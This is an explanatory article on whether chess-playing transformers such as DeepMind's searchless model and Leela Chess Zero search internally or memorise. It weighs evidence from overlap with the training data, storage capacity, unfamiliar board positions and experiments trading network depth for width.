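# Do chess transformers search or memorise? The evidence from width and depth

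## What would it mean for a chess network to search?

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and returns a move. Since the 1950s, the strong ones have worked by search. They play out possible continuations in memory, score the resulting positions, and choose the move whose continuations turn out best. In recent years, transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, have also reached grandmaster level against humans, with no search program attached. A transformer passes the position through a fixed stack of layers and outputs numbers that are used to choose the move.

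Researchers disagree about what happens in those layers. The network may recall stored answers, respond to patterns that recur from game to game, or work through future moves much as an engine does. Choosing between these possibilities requires a fairly exact idea of what a search is and what a transformer can do in a single run.

### How an engine searches

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) divides the classical chess engine into two parts. An evaluation function scores a position as it stands, from features such as material and king safety. A search function generates future positions and combines their scores. Alan Turing proposed this design in a 1952 paper, and Deep Blue still used it when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

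The rule for combining the scores is minimax. Suppose White has two moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. The tree then has four end positions, each two plies away (a ply is one move by one player). The evaluation function scores them, from White's side, at 3 and 6 after move A, and at 2 and 9 after move B. Black will pick the reply with the lowest score, which makes A worth 3 and B worth 2. White plays A because it is worth more, so the whole position is worth 3. The 9 doesn't affect the result, because Black would never allow it. The best line of play for both sides, here move A and the reply scored 3, is called the principal variation.

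Plaat leaves the fourth score in this tree blank because the engine never needs it. Once the search has found the 2, move B cannot be worth more than 2, while A already guarantees 3, so the engine can drop B without looking at Black's other reply. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, gives the same answer as the full calculation. A tree with *w* moves per position and *d* plies has *w*^*d* end positions. If the search tries the best moves first, pruning cuts that number to about its square root, for example from a million to a thousand, so the engine can look roughly twice as many plies ahead for the same effort. Engines get a good order by searching one ply ahead, then two, then three, and starting each round with the best moves from the round before.

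AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, searches differently. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it replaces the hand-made evaluation function with a neural network. The network outputs a policy, which is a probability for every legal move, and a value, which is an estimate of how the game will end for the side to move. Both outputs guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many short simulations from the current position. At each step down the tree, a simulation favours moves with a high policy probability, a high average value so far and few earlier visits. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and that value goes into the averages of the moves that led there.

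Suppose the policy gives a knight move 60 percent and a rook move 30 percent. The first simulations will mostly follow the knight. If the positions they reach keep getting poor values, the knight's average falls and later simulations turn to the rook. After a fixed number of simulations (800 per move in AlphaZero's training), the program chooses a move according to how often the simulations took each one. AlphaZero searches much more selectively than classical engines. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, the leading minimax engine, examined 70 million. It also averages the values of positions, whereas minimax takes the highest or lowest value. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging tends to cancel out the network's errors.

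The search also supplies the lessons from which the network learns. AlphaZero plays against itself, and training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term measures how far the value v was from the game's actual result z, which is 1, 0 or −1. The second measures how far the policy p was from π, the proportions in which the simulations chose each move. The third keeps the parameters small. So training pushes the policy towards immediately outputting the proportions that the search produced after hundreds of simulations.

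### What happens in a forward pass

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. The two main groups of chess networks use different tokens. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) introduced DeepMind's searchless transformer, which takes the position as a 77-character line of text in a standard notation, with one token for each character. The newer networks of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that recreated AlphaZero, use 64 tokens, one for each square of the board. Square tokens also help researchers, because an activation (a number the network computes along the way) belongs to a particular square, so they can examine what the network stores at h4, for example.

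The Leela network studied in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), for example, turns each square into a vector of 768 numbers, and this length is the network's width. The 64 vectors then pass through 15 layers, and the number of layers is the network's depth. Each layer adds its result to the vectors instead of replacing them, so every later layer can read what earlier layers added. This running record is called the residual stream.

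Each layer has two sublayers. The first, attention, moves information between squares. For every square it computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector, which holds the content to pass on. To update g6, it takes the dot product of g6's query with the key of each of the 64 squares, which gives 64 scores. Leela's networks add a term to these scores that depends on the whole board. Attention then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the vector at g6 receives the values of all the squares in those proportions. A layer runs 24 of these operations, called heads, in parallel. In some heads the weights follow the way a piece moves. A "knight head", for example, links squares a knight's jump apart.

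The second sublayer, the feed-forward network, processes each square's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix, which allows it to combine the information that attention has just gathered there. After the last layer, the network scores every pair of start and target squares, discards the illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into the policy. A separate output gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

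A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. The network's depth limits how many serial steps a pass can contain, where a serial step is a computation that cannot begin until an earlier one has finished. Each serial step needs a later sublayer than the step it depends on, and there are no sublayers after layer 15. More width lets the network hold and process more things at once, but does not add serial steps. A search program has no fixed limit on serial steps, because it can repeat its loop until it runs out of time.

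A network that plays without tree search may still make more than one pass per decision. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), the newest account of Leela's networks, distinguishes two ways of playing without tree search. A policy player makes one pass and takes the most probable move. A value player makes one pass for each legal move to evaluate the resulting position, then picks the best move, which amounts to a one-ply search outside the network. The main model of Ruoss and colleagues is somewhere in between. It takes the present position and one candidate move as input, and outputs that move's action-value, an estimate of the chance of winning after it. An average position has about 30 legal moves, so choosing a move takes about 30 passes. Any looking ahead beyond the candidate move has to happen within a single pass.

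### The networks and how researchers measure them

DeepMind's largest searchless model has 270 million parameters, 16 layers and a width of 1,024. Ruoss and colleagues trained it on 15.3 billion action-values, obtained by running Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on each legal move in positions from ten million online games. Leela's networks learn from self-play games in which tree search chooses the moves. The 109-million-parameter version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches that an earlier Leela network produced.

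Elo, one of two measures of strength that recur in this literature, is a rating scale on which only differences are meaningful. A player with a lead of D points has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), so a lead of 100 points means about 64 percent. Human ratings run from roughly 500 for weak players to 3,000 for the strongest. Ratings also depend on the opponents. On the website Lichess, the 270-million-parameter model reached 2895 against humans but 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that humans resign lost games while bots play on, and that bots may punish the model's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

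The other measure is the share of chess puzzles that a player solves. A puzzle is a position with a winning sequence, and Ruoss and colleagues count it as solved only if every move matches that sequence. Their largest model solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles. Leela-CF, the strongest network in the *Chessformer* tests, solved 93.5 percent as a policy player, with a single pass per move, and 97.2 percent as a value player, so scores can't rise much further.

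External search still adds a great deal. In the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, a Leela network had an Elo rating of 2292 when it played from its policy alone and 2858 with 400 simulations per move. But neither Elo nor puzzle accuracy shows how a network chooses its moves, because an impossibly large table with the right answer for every position would come first on both.

### Four accounts of the same move

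Jenner and colleagues use a mating position that illustrates the ways a network might choose a move. Black's king is in the corner on h8, behind a pawn on h7, and the white queen covers the escape square g8. White moves a knight to g6 with check, and Black's only legal reply is to take it with the pawn. This opens the h-file, and the white rook moves from d4 to h4 to give checkmate. The sequence takes three plies and starts by giving up the knight. How might a network that outputs the knight move have found it?

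The network might have stored the answer, which is called *position memorisation*. In that case, this exact board occurred in training, and the parameters hold the entry "knight to g6" for it, as a lookup table would. The network does not reason about the rook or the open file. If an idle pawn on the far side of the board moved one square, the entry would no longer apply.

*Pattern recognition* still works when the pawn is shifted. The training data contained many boards with a cornered king, a covered g8, a knight within reach of g6 and a rook that could get to the h-file, and the network has learned features that respond to this combination and raise the probability of the knight move. Such a pattern can span several moves. It can require that h4 be free for the rook and exclude boards where a black bishop can drop back to h6 and block the check. But these are all facts about the present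 board, which the network can check in parallel, and it can learn the bishop exception only if the training data included such cases.

In *look-ahead*, some activations represent later moves, and the network uses them to choose the present one. Here the pawn captures on g6, the rook moves to h4, and the king has no escape square. The order matters because the rook gives mate only once the h-pawn has left its file. The network therefore has to work out each step from the one before, then use the result to evaluate the first move. If a bishop could block on h6, the network would account for it at the end of the sequence, using whatever mechanism handles blocking pieces in general, even if this particular block never occurred in training.

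*Search* also involves comparing alternative lines. The network would follow both the knight sacrifice and, say, a quiet knight retreat, evaluate each line, and prefer the move with the better evaluation. On Black's turns, it would compare the possible replies, using minimax or a rougher equivalent. The mating position requires little comparison because Black has only one legal reply and no other White move can beat a forced mate. Following that one line is enough to choose the move, so the position is a good test for look-ahead but a poor one for search.

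### Why the accounts shade into one another

The four descriptions lie along a continuum. A feature that detects when a bishop can block the rook's check might work only for a rook on h4 and a bishop arriving on h6. A more general feature might also cover a rook on h3, any rook on the h-file, or the mirror image in the other corner. A still broader one would handle every blocking piece and every long-range attack, including attacks on a queen. Each step replaces several stored cases with one shared computation. The range runs from a lookup table to an exhaustive tree search that stores little beyond the rules of the game. The boundary between pattern recognition and look-ahead is partly a matter of definition, and some critics doubt that evidence from inside a network can separate the two.

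A network may also combine several methods. Since every layer adds to the residual stream, a quick pattern match in an early layer can raise the score of the knight move, and a slower computation in a later layer can confirm or cancel that increase. The balance between methods may vary by position. Jenner and colleagues claim look-ahead only for some positions, and they point out that human players also judge many positions by rules of thumb when there are no tactics to calculate.

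Classical engines mix search and memorisation. The 2016 version of Stockfish, as Silver and colleagues describe it, took its first moves from an opening book. For endings with six pieces or fewer, it read the best move from a precomputed table, which is plain memorisation. Its evaluation function was a weighted sum of hand-made patterns such as trapped pieces and pawn structure. Stockfish used search to combine these parts, and it still counts as searching even though it also had a table.

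### Looking ahead without comparing

Erik Jenner and his co-authors reserve the word "search" for weighing several lines of play against each other, and they did not test whether Leela's network does this. Their evidence for look-ahead concerns future moves along a single best line. They chose this focus partly for practical reasons. Jenner told the podcast host Filan, in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that finding a clear search tree inside the network would have been ideal, but that the team had to settle for the broader claim that the network represents moves it is likely to make later and uses them in choosing the current one. They used only puzzles in which the opponent has one obvious reply, so that there was one known future move to look for.

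This modest definition does not specify an algorithm. The network might work backward from an attractive checkmate to the move that prepares it, or forward from each candidate move. It might even follow one promising line, find a flaw in it, and fall back on a move that is safe in most similar positions. That last procedure looks ahead without comparing lines, so it would do badly when two sharp lines both look playable but only one is sound.

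Jenner also described to Filan an informal test that comes closer to testing for search. He and his colleagues set up a handful of positions in which two different first moves lead to much the same mate. When they interfered with one of the moves inside the network, its evaluation of the position stayed high. When they interfered with both, it dropped by more than the two separate effects combined. A network that takes the better of two lines, as White does at the top of a minimax tree, would behave like this, but the test never became a proper experiment. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) has since reported more systematic evidence that Leela's network takes several lines into account.

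### Imitating a search engine

Both groups of networks learned from the results of search, but this does not show that they learned to search. Training only compares the network's number with the engine's number and adjusts the parameters to shrink the difference, so any internal method that produces the same numbers does equally well. Stockfish's endgame tables, for example, give the same move as the exhaustive analysis that produced them, but finding that move takes only reading a single entry.

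The amount of computation available also limits how a network can search. Monroe and colleagues trained Leela-CF on games in which the teacher, a network of about 100 million parameters, searched 600 nodes for every move. Leela-CF has 191 million parameters and chooses a move in one pass. If the computation per pass grows in proportion to the parameters, and the teacher runs one pass per node, Leela-CF uses about a three-hundredth of its teacher's computation per move. It therefore cannot be repeating the teacher's search node by node. With that much computation, it could be doing a compressed search over a few promising lines or drawing on a very large stock of patterns.

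Ruoss and colleagues call their approach amortized planning, meaning that Stockfish does the heavy computation in advance, when it labels the training data, and the network then approximates the answer with much less computation. Because the model performs well on boards it never saw in training, they conclude that the transformer has learned an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based algorithm. Their results do show that the network approximates the algorithm's *outputs*, though imperfectly. In their tournament the model was rated 2299, while Stockfish, with the time limit used to produce the training data, was rated 2711. These ratings don't show whether the network also approximates the algorithm's steps. Training without Stockfish's labels wouldn't rule out search either. A network that learned only from the final results of games could still learn to search, if searching reduced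 its errors and its layers could carry out the computation.

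## Could the network have memorised the positions it plays?

Position memorisation is the easiest of the four accounts to test, because it predicts strong play on boards from the training data and weak play on other boards. DeepMind's searchless transformer suits the test well because its training data, ChessBench, is public.

### The training data and the rating

The ten million games in ChessBench date from February 2023, and most were between humans of widely varying strength. Ruoss and colleagues discarded duplicate boards, which left about 530 million. Stockfish would have needed about 8,680 days, or nearly 24 years, to produce the 15.3 billion action-values without parallel processing.

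Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A standard formula turns a score of c centipawns into a winning chance of 100/(1 + exp(−0.00368208c)) percent, so a one-pawn advantage gives about a 59 percent chance of winning. Ruoss and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 100 percent into 128 equal bins and trained the network to predict the right bin. Training ran for ten million steps of 4,096 examples each, or 2.67 passes over the data, so the network trained on each label only two or three times.

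The rating of 2895 against humans is based on 174 blitz games, and the much lower rating against bots on 228. The network had some outside help in these games. Its input is only the current board, so it cannot detect that a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. A hand-written rule therefore set the winning chance of such moves to 50 percent. Forced mates all fall into the top bin, so the network could not distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five and sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. When its five best moves all scored above 99 percent and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played Stockfish's choice among them. Stockfish therefore helped finish some of the won games, but the network had to reach the winning positions by itself.

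Chess masters who reviewed the games traced most of the DeepMind network's losses against bots to a single tactical blunder in each game. In one game, the network took a pawn with its bishop and lost the bishop to a simple pawn advance. Still, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes another such network, Leela's BT4, as reaching grandmaster level from its policy alone.

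### Boards the network had not seen

The test boards came from 1,000 Lichess games played a month later. Of these boards, 14.7 percent also occur in the training data, mostly positions from the first moves of a game. Ruoss and colleagues left them in because removing them would have made the test set unlike real play. Only 1.33 percent of the 10,000 puzzles, or 133, have starting positions that appear in the training data. The largest network solved about 9,540 puzzles. Even if it solved all 133 of the overlapping ones from memory, it also solved about 9,407 of the other 9,867, or 95 percent.

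This check catches only identical boards. If a training board differs from a puzzle by one pawn that doesn't affect the solution, the puzzle counts as new, although a network that had learned the training board might need little further computation to solve it. The overlap figures are strong evidence against a lookup table but provide little evidence about more flexible forms of memorisation.

The training curves are a second source of evidence. A network that stores individual answers overfits, meaning that its errors keep falling on the training data but level off or rise on new data. Ruoss and colleagues found no overfitting in their three main networks, which had 9, 136 and 270 million parameters. The larger networks made smaller errors on both the training and the test boards.

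Overfitting does appear when the training set is small enough. A separate experiment trained networks of 400,000 to 34 million parameters on 10,000, 100,000 and one million games. The networks of 7 million parameters or more overfitted on 10,000 games, but no network overfitted on 100,000. Every run had the same number of steps, however, so the networks made about 295 passes over the smallest set, 30 over the middle one and 3 over the largest. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more boards from the effect of fewer repeats. The 270-million-parameter network had both many boards and few repeats, with 15.3 billion labels and fewer than three passes.

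Real games all begin from the same position and often follow the same first moves, so a network trained on boards at their natural frequency is trained on the popular openings many times. Uniform sampling instead draws every distinct board equally often. A 9-million-parameter network solved 83.3 percent of puzzles after uniform sampling and 49.9 percent after natural sampling. It matched Stockfish's best move on 63.0 percent of test boards after uniform sampling and 48.2 percent after natural sampling. The test set also contained each board only once, which favours uniform sampling, so the size of the gap should be treated with some caution. But the strong play clearly did not come from repeated training on common positions, since the starting position appeared only a handful of times under uniform sampling.

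### How much could 270 million parameters store?

Another approach is to ask whether the network has enough capacity to store the answers. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information a transformer can store. They distinguish unintended memorisation, which is what a model retains about its particular training examples, from generalisation, which is what it has learned about the process that generated them. For instance, a model that gives the right value for 2¹⁰⁰ may have stored that answer or may have learned to multiply.

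One study measured storage alone by training small language models on random sequences of tokens, which contain nothing to generalise from. The information in such a data set is known exactly, so the number of bits a model has memorised is that amount minus the length to which the trained model can compress the data. As the data sets grew, this number rose and then levelled off at a value roughly proportional to the model's size, about 3.6 bits per parameter.

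For the chess network, the sum is short. One of 128 bins takes log₂ 128 = 7 bits to record.

- Capacity: 270 million parameters × 3.6 bits ≈ 0.97 billion bits
- Labels: 15.3 billion × 7 bits ≈ 107 billion bits
- Capacity per label: 0.97 ÷ 15.3 ≈ 0.06 bits

The network could therefore store less than one percent of its labels exactly. The same calculation for the smaller networks gives a rough check on the method, because their overfitting results are known. Those runs used 32 bins, so each label takes 5 bits.

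| Parameters | Training games | Passes over the data | Bits in each label | Capacity per label (bits) | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 10,000 | 295 | 5 | 0.4 | no |
| 7 million | 10,000 | 295 | 5 | 1.5 | yes |
| 34 million | 10,000 | 295 | 5 | 7.0 | yes |
| 7 million | 100,000 | 30 | 5 | 0.15 | no |
| 34 million | 100,000 | 30 | 5 | 0.7 | no |
| 270 million | 10,000,000 | 2.67 | 7 | 0.06 | no |

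Overfitting begins at about the network size one would expect. On 10,000 games, the 34-million-parameter network had room for every label, and the 7-million-parameter network had room for nearly a third of the raw information. Both overfit. The 2-million-parameter network had room for less than a tenth of the raw information and did not overfit.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter does not hold for all transformers. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same method to another family of small transformers and found 0.78 bits per parameter, which would give the chess network about 0.014 bits per label. Morris and colleagues also needed hundreds of passes over their data to reach 3.6 bits, far more than the chess network had. A lookup table would not fit even if 3.6 bits were too low an estimate. If each parameter were a 32-bit number with every bit used for storage, the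 total would be 8.6 billion bits, or about half a bit per label.

This rules out only verbatim storage, because chess labels are much more predictable than random tokens. Most legal moves are bad, so low winning chances are far more common than high ones. The 30 or so moves in a position tend to have related values, as do successive boards from one game. The labels must therefore compress to well under 7 bits each.

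A player needs only the best move for each board. Storing that move takes about 5 bits (log₂ 30), so a table for 530 million boards would take about 2.6 billion bits. That is less than three times the network's estimated capacity, before any compression, so lack of space is a weak argument against such a table. The puzzles are a better argument, because the table would lack entries for nearly all of them.

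Compressing the labels would in any case move the network away from memorising them. To store them in less space, it has to exploit what they have in common, for instance that moves which lose the queen for nothing usually have low values, and that knowledge also applies to new positions. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual examples until they reached capacity, then memorised less and generalised more. One explanation they mention is that a model without room for every example has to share information between examples.

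### From new boards to an algorithm

Based on such results, Ruoss and colleagues argue that the network has learned an approximate version of Stockfish's algorithm and that transformers are not "mere" statistical pattern recognizers. But pattern recognition also works on new boards, so success on unseen boards is consistent with both views.

One of the games that the masters reviewed suggests that the network is not a faithful copy of Stockfish's algorithm. Playing Black, the network gave up a rook for a knight on b4 and rated its position as better. Stockfish chose a different move and rated White's position as better, and the masters agreed with Stockfish. On its next move, the network reversed its evaluation. A player who had looked that far ahead would have reached the new evaluation before giving up the rook. This is only one game, and the network may look ahead in others.

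A stricter test would use positions without familiar patterns. The rules of chess apply to any position, so a network that had learned to calculate with them should handle strange positions better than one that relies on resemblance to ordinary games.

### Strange boards and changed rules

Ruoss and colleagues first tested for memorisation with Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, which makes memorised openings useless. Their 9-million-parameter network, rated 2054 in ordinary blitz, reached only 1539. Lichess rates the variant separately, so the 515-point gap is approximate. They concluded that the network could not handle the change.

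Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) studied this more systematically in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a network with the same architecture as DeepMind's largest, but on Stockfish's best moves instead of action-values. Before training, they removed every board that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as one with three white queens or two white bishops on light squares. These boards made up about 0.4 percent of the data. The network chose from all 1,968 moves that can occur in chess, with no filter for illegal ones, so it had to avoid illegal moves by itself.

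| Boards | Legal moves (%) | Same move as Stockfish (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100 | 70.5 |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6 | 67.7 |
| Ordinary test boards | 100 | 56.3 |
| Test boards with extra pieces of one type | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 |
| Up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 |

The network almost always followed the rules, even on the unfamiliar puzzles, where it made only four illegal moves in 1,000. Each time, it moved a pinned piece, one that shields its own king from attack. The move was normal for that type of piece but exposed the king. Pins appeared in 342 of these puzzles, and the network handled the great majority of them correctly.

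Move quality is harder to judge, because agreement with Stockfish depends on how many good moves a position has. An opening position has several, and a player with 15 knights may have dozens. The puzzles allow the fairest comparison, since each has a single solution. The network found the complete solution in 58.8 percent of the ordinary puzzles and 54.7 percent of those with promoted pieces. A table of stored positions would not have contained any of the puzzles in the second group.

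In 959 Chess960 starting positions, the network opened by advancing the d-pawn or the c-pawn two squares 72 percent of the time, although the pieces behind the pawns were arranged differently each time. Stockfish's two most common moves accounted for only 31 percent of its choices. The network seems to play the usual opening moves out of habit, even in positions where the reasons for them may no longer apply.

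Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play full games against five deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish. It scored 61 percent in standard chess and 36 percent in Chess960. Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games, so an unfamiliar opening move cannot fully explain the lower score. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king and Black has to capture every pawn, the network scored 15 percent against a Stockfish variant that supports the rules. Nearly all its moves were legal, and it won 76 of 250 games as Black, whose goal it had never met in training.

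On Lichess, by contrast, the network's ratings in standard chess and Chess960 were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and openings, so they too play worse in Chess960, while Stockfish calculates the same way in both. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is loose because the network's opponents were human in 57 percent of the Chess960 games and only 14 percent of the standard ones. The ratings also show that this network is much weaker than DeepMind's, which may cope better with unfamiliar positions.

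In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) trained probes on DeepMind's own 270-million-parameter network. Probes are small classifiers that detect a concept from a network's activations. Probes trained on standard positions recognised knight outposts, squares where a knight is safe from enemy pawns, with 83.6 percent accuracy in those positions and 72.4 percent in Chess960. For control of the centre, accuracy fell less, from 77.2 to 72.9 percent. Lomasov and colleagues take these drops as a sign that the network matches memorised configurations and lacks the abstract concepts.

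The probes may be partly responsible, because they were also trained only on standard positions and may have picked up regularities that Chess960 lacks. The estimates are rough, with just 40 Chess960 positions per concept. And a probe tests whether a classifier can find a concept in the activations, not whether the network uses it to choose a move.

Systems that search also play worse on strange boards, so a drop in strength there is weaker evidence of memorisation. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested Leela, with two seconds of tree search per move, and several general-purpose language models on 500 well-known opening positions and 500 boards with pieces placed at random. Leela's moves were on average 4 centipawns worse than Stockfish's best on the openings and 54 centipawns worse on the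 random boards. For Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model set to its lowest level of reasoning, the average loss rose from 14 to 729 centipawns. It made illegal moves on more than half of the random boards, and each was counted as a loss of 1,000 centipawns.

Leela made no illegal moves, but its program supplies the list of legal ones, so only its loss of accuracy is informative. Random boards tend to be full of tactics, which may account for some of that loss. The rest could come from Leela's evaluations, which it learned from ordinary games, because a search that compares inaccurate evaluations can choose worse moves. A transformer that searched internally would have the same weakness, so poorer play in Chess960 does not rule out search.

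## What happens when a chess network is made deeper instead of wider?

Tests on unfamiliar boards could not distinguish pattern recognition from search. Researchers can instead vary the network's shape while keeping the number of parameters fixed, using either many narrow layers or a few wide ones. The four accounts differ on how much this choice should matter.

### What each account predicts

If chess networks worked like lookup tables, a deep network and a shallow one of the same size should play about equally well. Morris and colleagues found that storage capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the two networks should hold about the same number of answers.

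Pattern recognition needs width to represent many features at once, and some depth to build complex features from simple ones. In the mating position with the knight sacrifice, an early layer might detect that the white queen covers g8 and that the rook can reach h4, and a later layer might combine these facts with the cornered king. A few layers should be enough for this, and beyond that, extra width should help more than extra depth because it lets the network represent more patterns.

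Looking ahead takes more serial steps as the line gets longer. In the same position, the network has to work out the capture on g6, the rook check and the mate in that order. Each step that needs information from another square requires another attention sublayer, and a two-layer network has only two. Extra layers should therefore help most in positions where the winning line is long.

Search also needs width to hold alternative lines side by side, and no layer can hold anything like a full tree. With about 30 legal moves in each position, there are about 900 positions after two plies and 27,000 after three. DeepMind's largest network passes 79 tokens of 1,024 numbers each from one layer to the next, or about 81,000 numbers. That is about three numbers for each position three plies ahead, compared with all 81,000 if the network evaluates only the current position. This network takes one candidate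 move as input, so each pass has to cover only a thirtieth of the tree, but that lets it look just one ply further ahead with the same width.

Chess engines visit positions one after another, so they need to store little more than the current line and a few scores. Alpha-beta pruning depends on this one-at-a-time order. A network with 8 or 16 layers has too few steps to search this way, so an internal search would have to be selective from the start. If it followed the three most promising moves at each of three plies, it would need to represent 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 positions. The largest network would then have about 2,000 numbers for each position.

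These predictions overlap. If a few extra layers improve play at a constant parameter count, that counts against a lookup table but fits the other three accounts. Checking whether the deeper networks gain most on long lines of play would help distinguish look-ahead from pattern recognition.

### The same parameters in more layers

In the most direct experiment, Ruoss and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of layers, adjusting the width to keep each at about 9 million parameters. They reasoned that a transformer might spread the steps of an iterative computation, such as a search, across its layers, so a deeper network could perform more steps.

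The experiment appears in two versions of the paper, the first published in February 2024 under its original title, *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. Each network trained for five million steps on positions from one million games, then attempted 1,000 puzzles. The later version adds a 32-layer network and gives new scores for the others. The widths in the table are estimates, explained below.

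| Layers | Estimated width | Puzzles solved, first version (%) | Puzzles solved, later version (%) | Same move as Stockfish on test boards, first version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 512 | 62.3 | 54.7 | 54.4 |
| 4 | 362 | 76.2 | 40.5 | 59.9 |
| 8 | 256 | 81.3 | 79.5 | 62.3 |
| 16 | 181 | 80.4 | 81.3 | 62.3 |
| 32 | 128 | – | 79.5 | – |

Adding layers clearly helps at first. In both versions of the paper by Ruoss and colleagues, the 8-layer network solves at least about 20 percentage points more puzzles than the 2-layer network with the same number of parameters. A lookup table would not improve with depth in this way. Beyond 8 layers, the share of puzzles solved is nearly flat. Ruoss and colleagues put the saturation point at around 8 layers in the first version and around 16 in the later one.

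The gains up to 8 layers at first look like evidence for look-ahead, because they are much larger on puzzles than on ordinary boards. Going from 2 to 8 layers halved the share of unsolved puzzles, from 37.7 to 18.7 percent, but cut the share of test boards on which the network disagreed with Stockfish by only a sixth, from 45.6 to 37.7 percent.

But ordinary boards often have several good moves, which limits agreement with Stockfish. Even the 270-million-parameter network agreed with it on only 69.4 percent of test boards in the first version. The small network's gap to that larger network roughly halved, from 15.0 points at 2 layers to 7.1 at 8 layers. On puzzles, the gap fell from 31.2 points to 12.2. Proportionally, depth therefore helped with ordinary moves nearly as much as with tactics, which suggests that it improved the network's evaluations generally and not just its ability to follow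 longer lines.

Ruoss and colleagues sorted the puzzles by difficulty for their largest network, but they give only the overall score for the depth series. A breakdown by solution length would be more informative.

### What the extra layers cost

Every added layer has to take its parameters from somewhere. In DeepMind's networks, the attention sublayer has four square matrices, which produce the queries, keys, values and output. At width *d*, they contain 4*d*² parameters. The feed-forward sublayer is a gated version with three matrices instead of the usual two. Its inner vector is wider than the main one by a ratio called the widening factor, and at a factor of 4 the three matrices contain 12*d*² parameters. A network with *L* layers therefore has about

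16 × *L* × *d*²

parameters, plus a small number for reading the input and producing the output. The formula fits all three of DeepMind's main networks. Eight layers at width 256 come to 8.4 million, eight at width 1,024 to 134 million, and sixteen at width 1,024 to 268 million.

With 8.4 million parameters, a 2-layer network can have a width of 512, while a 32-layer network can have only 128. The deepest network has sixteen times as many serial steps as the shallowest, but a quarter of the width at each step. If the 32-layer network followed the 39 positions of the narrow search described above, it would have about 260 numbers for each, compared with more than 1,000 in the 2-layer network. A flat curve could therefore mean that additional layers are useless for chess, or that they help but the lost width cancels the benefit.

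The real widths may differ from these estimates, because Ruoss and colleagues also varied the widening factor. Their code's README lists only the three main networks and gives no settings for the depth series. A 2-layer network could have kept the width at 256 by raising the widening factor to 20. But the 32-layer network must have been narrower than the 8-layer one, whatever its exact settings, because at width 256 its attention matrices alone would have used up the 8.4 million parameters, leaving none for the feed-forward sublayers.

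### How far to trust the plateau

There is very little evidence for moving the saturation point from 8 layers to 16. In the later version, the networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers scored 79.5, 81.3 and 79.5 percent, so the largest difference is 1.8 percentage points. With 1,000 puzzles and a success rate of about 80 percent, the standard error of a score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.3 points. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this implies because all three networks attempted the same puzzles. But training involves chance, so two networks with identical settings can score differently. Other 8-layer networks in the later version's experiments scored 80.6 and 82.0 percent, and the second of these scores is higher than the 16-layer network's.

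The evidence for some kind of plateau is stronger. On the test boards in the first version, the 8-layer and 16-layer networks both matched Stockfish's move 62.3 percent of the time. With more than 62,000 boards, the standard error is about 0.2 points. A third measure compares the network's ranking of all legal moves with Stockfish's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It rose from 0.219 at 2 layers to 0.254 at 8, but only to 0.255 at 16.

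In the later version, the 4-layer network solved 40.5 percent of the puzzles, well below the 2-layer network and 36 points below the 4-layer network in the first version. Sampling error is far too small to explain this, and none of the four accounts implies that a network should get worse going from two layers to four and better again at eight. The training run most likely went wrong, perhaps because the learning rate did not suit that network's shape.

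The 2-layer score also fell by 7.6 points between the versions, while the scores at 8 and 16 layers changed by less than 2 points. If the wide, shallow networks were harder to train in the later experiment, that difficulty explains part of the apparent benefit of depth there. The first version, in which scores rise smoothly with depth, is probably the better guide to the gains from the first added layers.

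Neither version includes game ratings for the depth series, and a plateau in puzzle accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a plateau in playing strength. This may not matter much, because Ruoss and colleagues found that the two correlated well in their experiments on network size. But *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes a searchless chess network whose tactics improved after further training on a fixed set of positions, while its strength in whole games collapsed.

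### Adding layers with a different training target

Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) report a second depth series in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*. They trained a plain transformer on boards from 100,000 Lichess games to output Stockfish's best move. They also trained DiffuSearch, which predicts the next few moves and the boards between them as well as the move to play.

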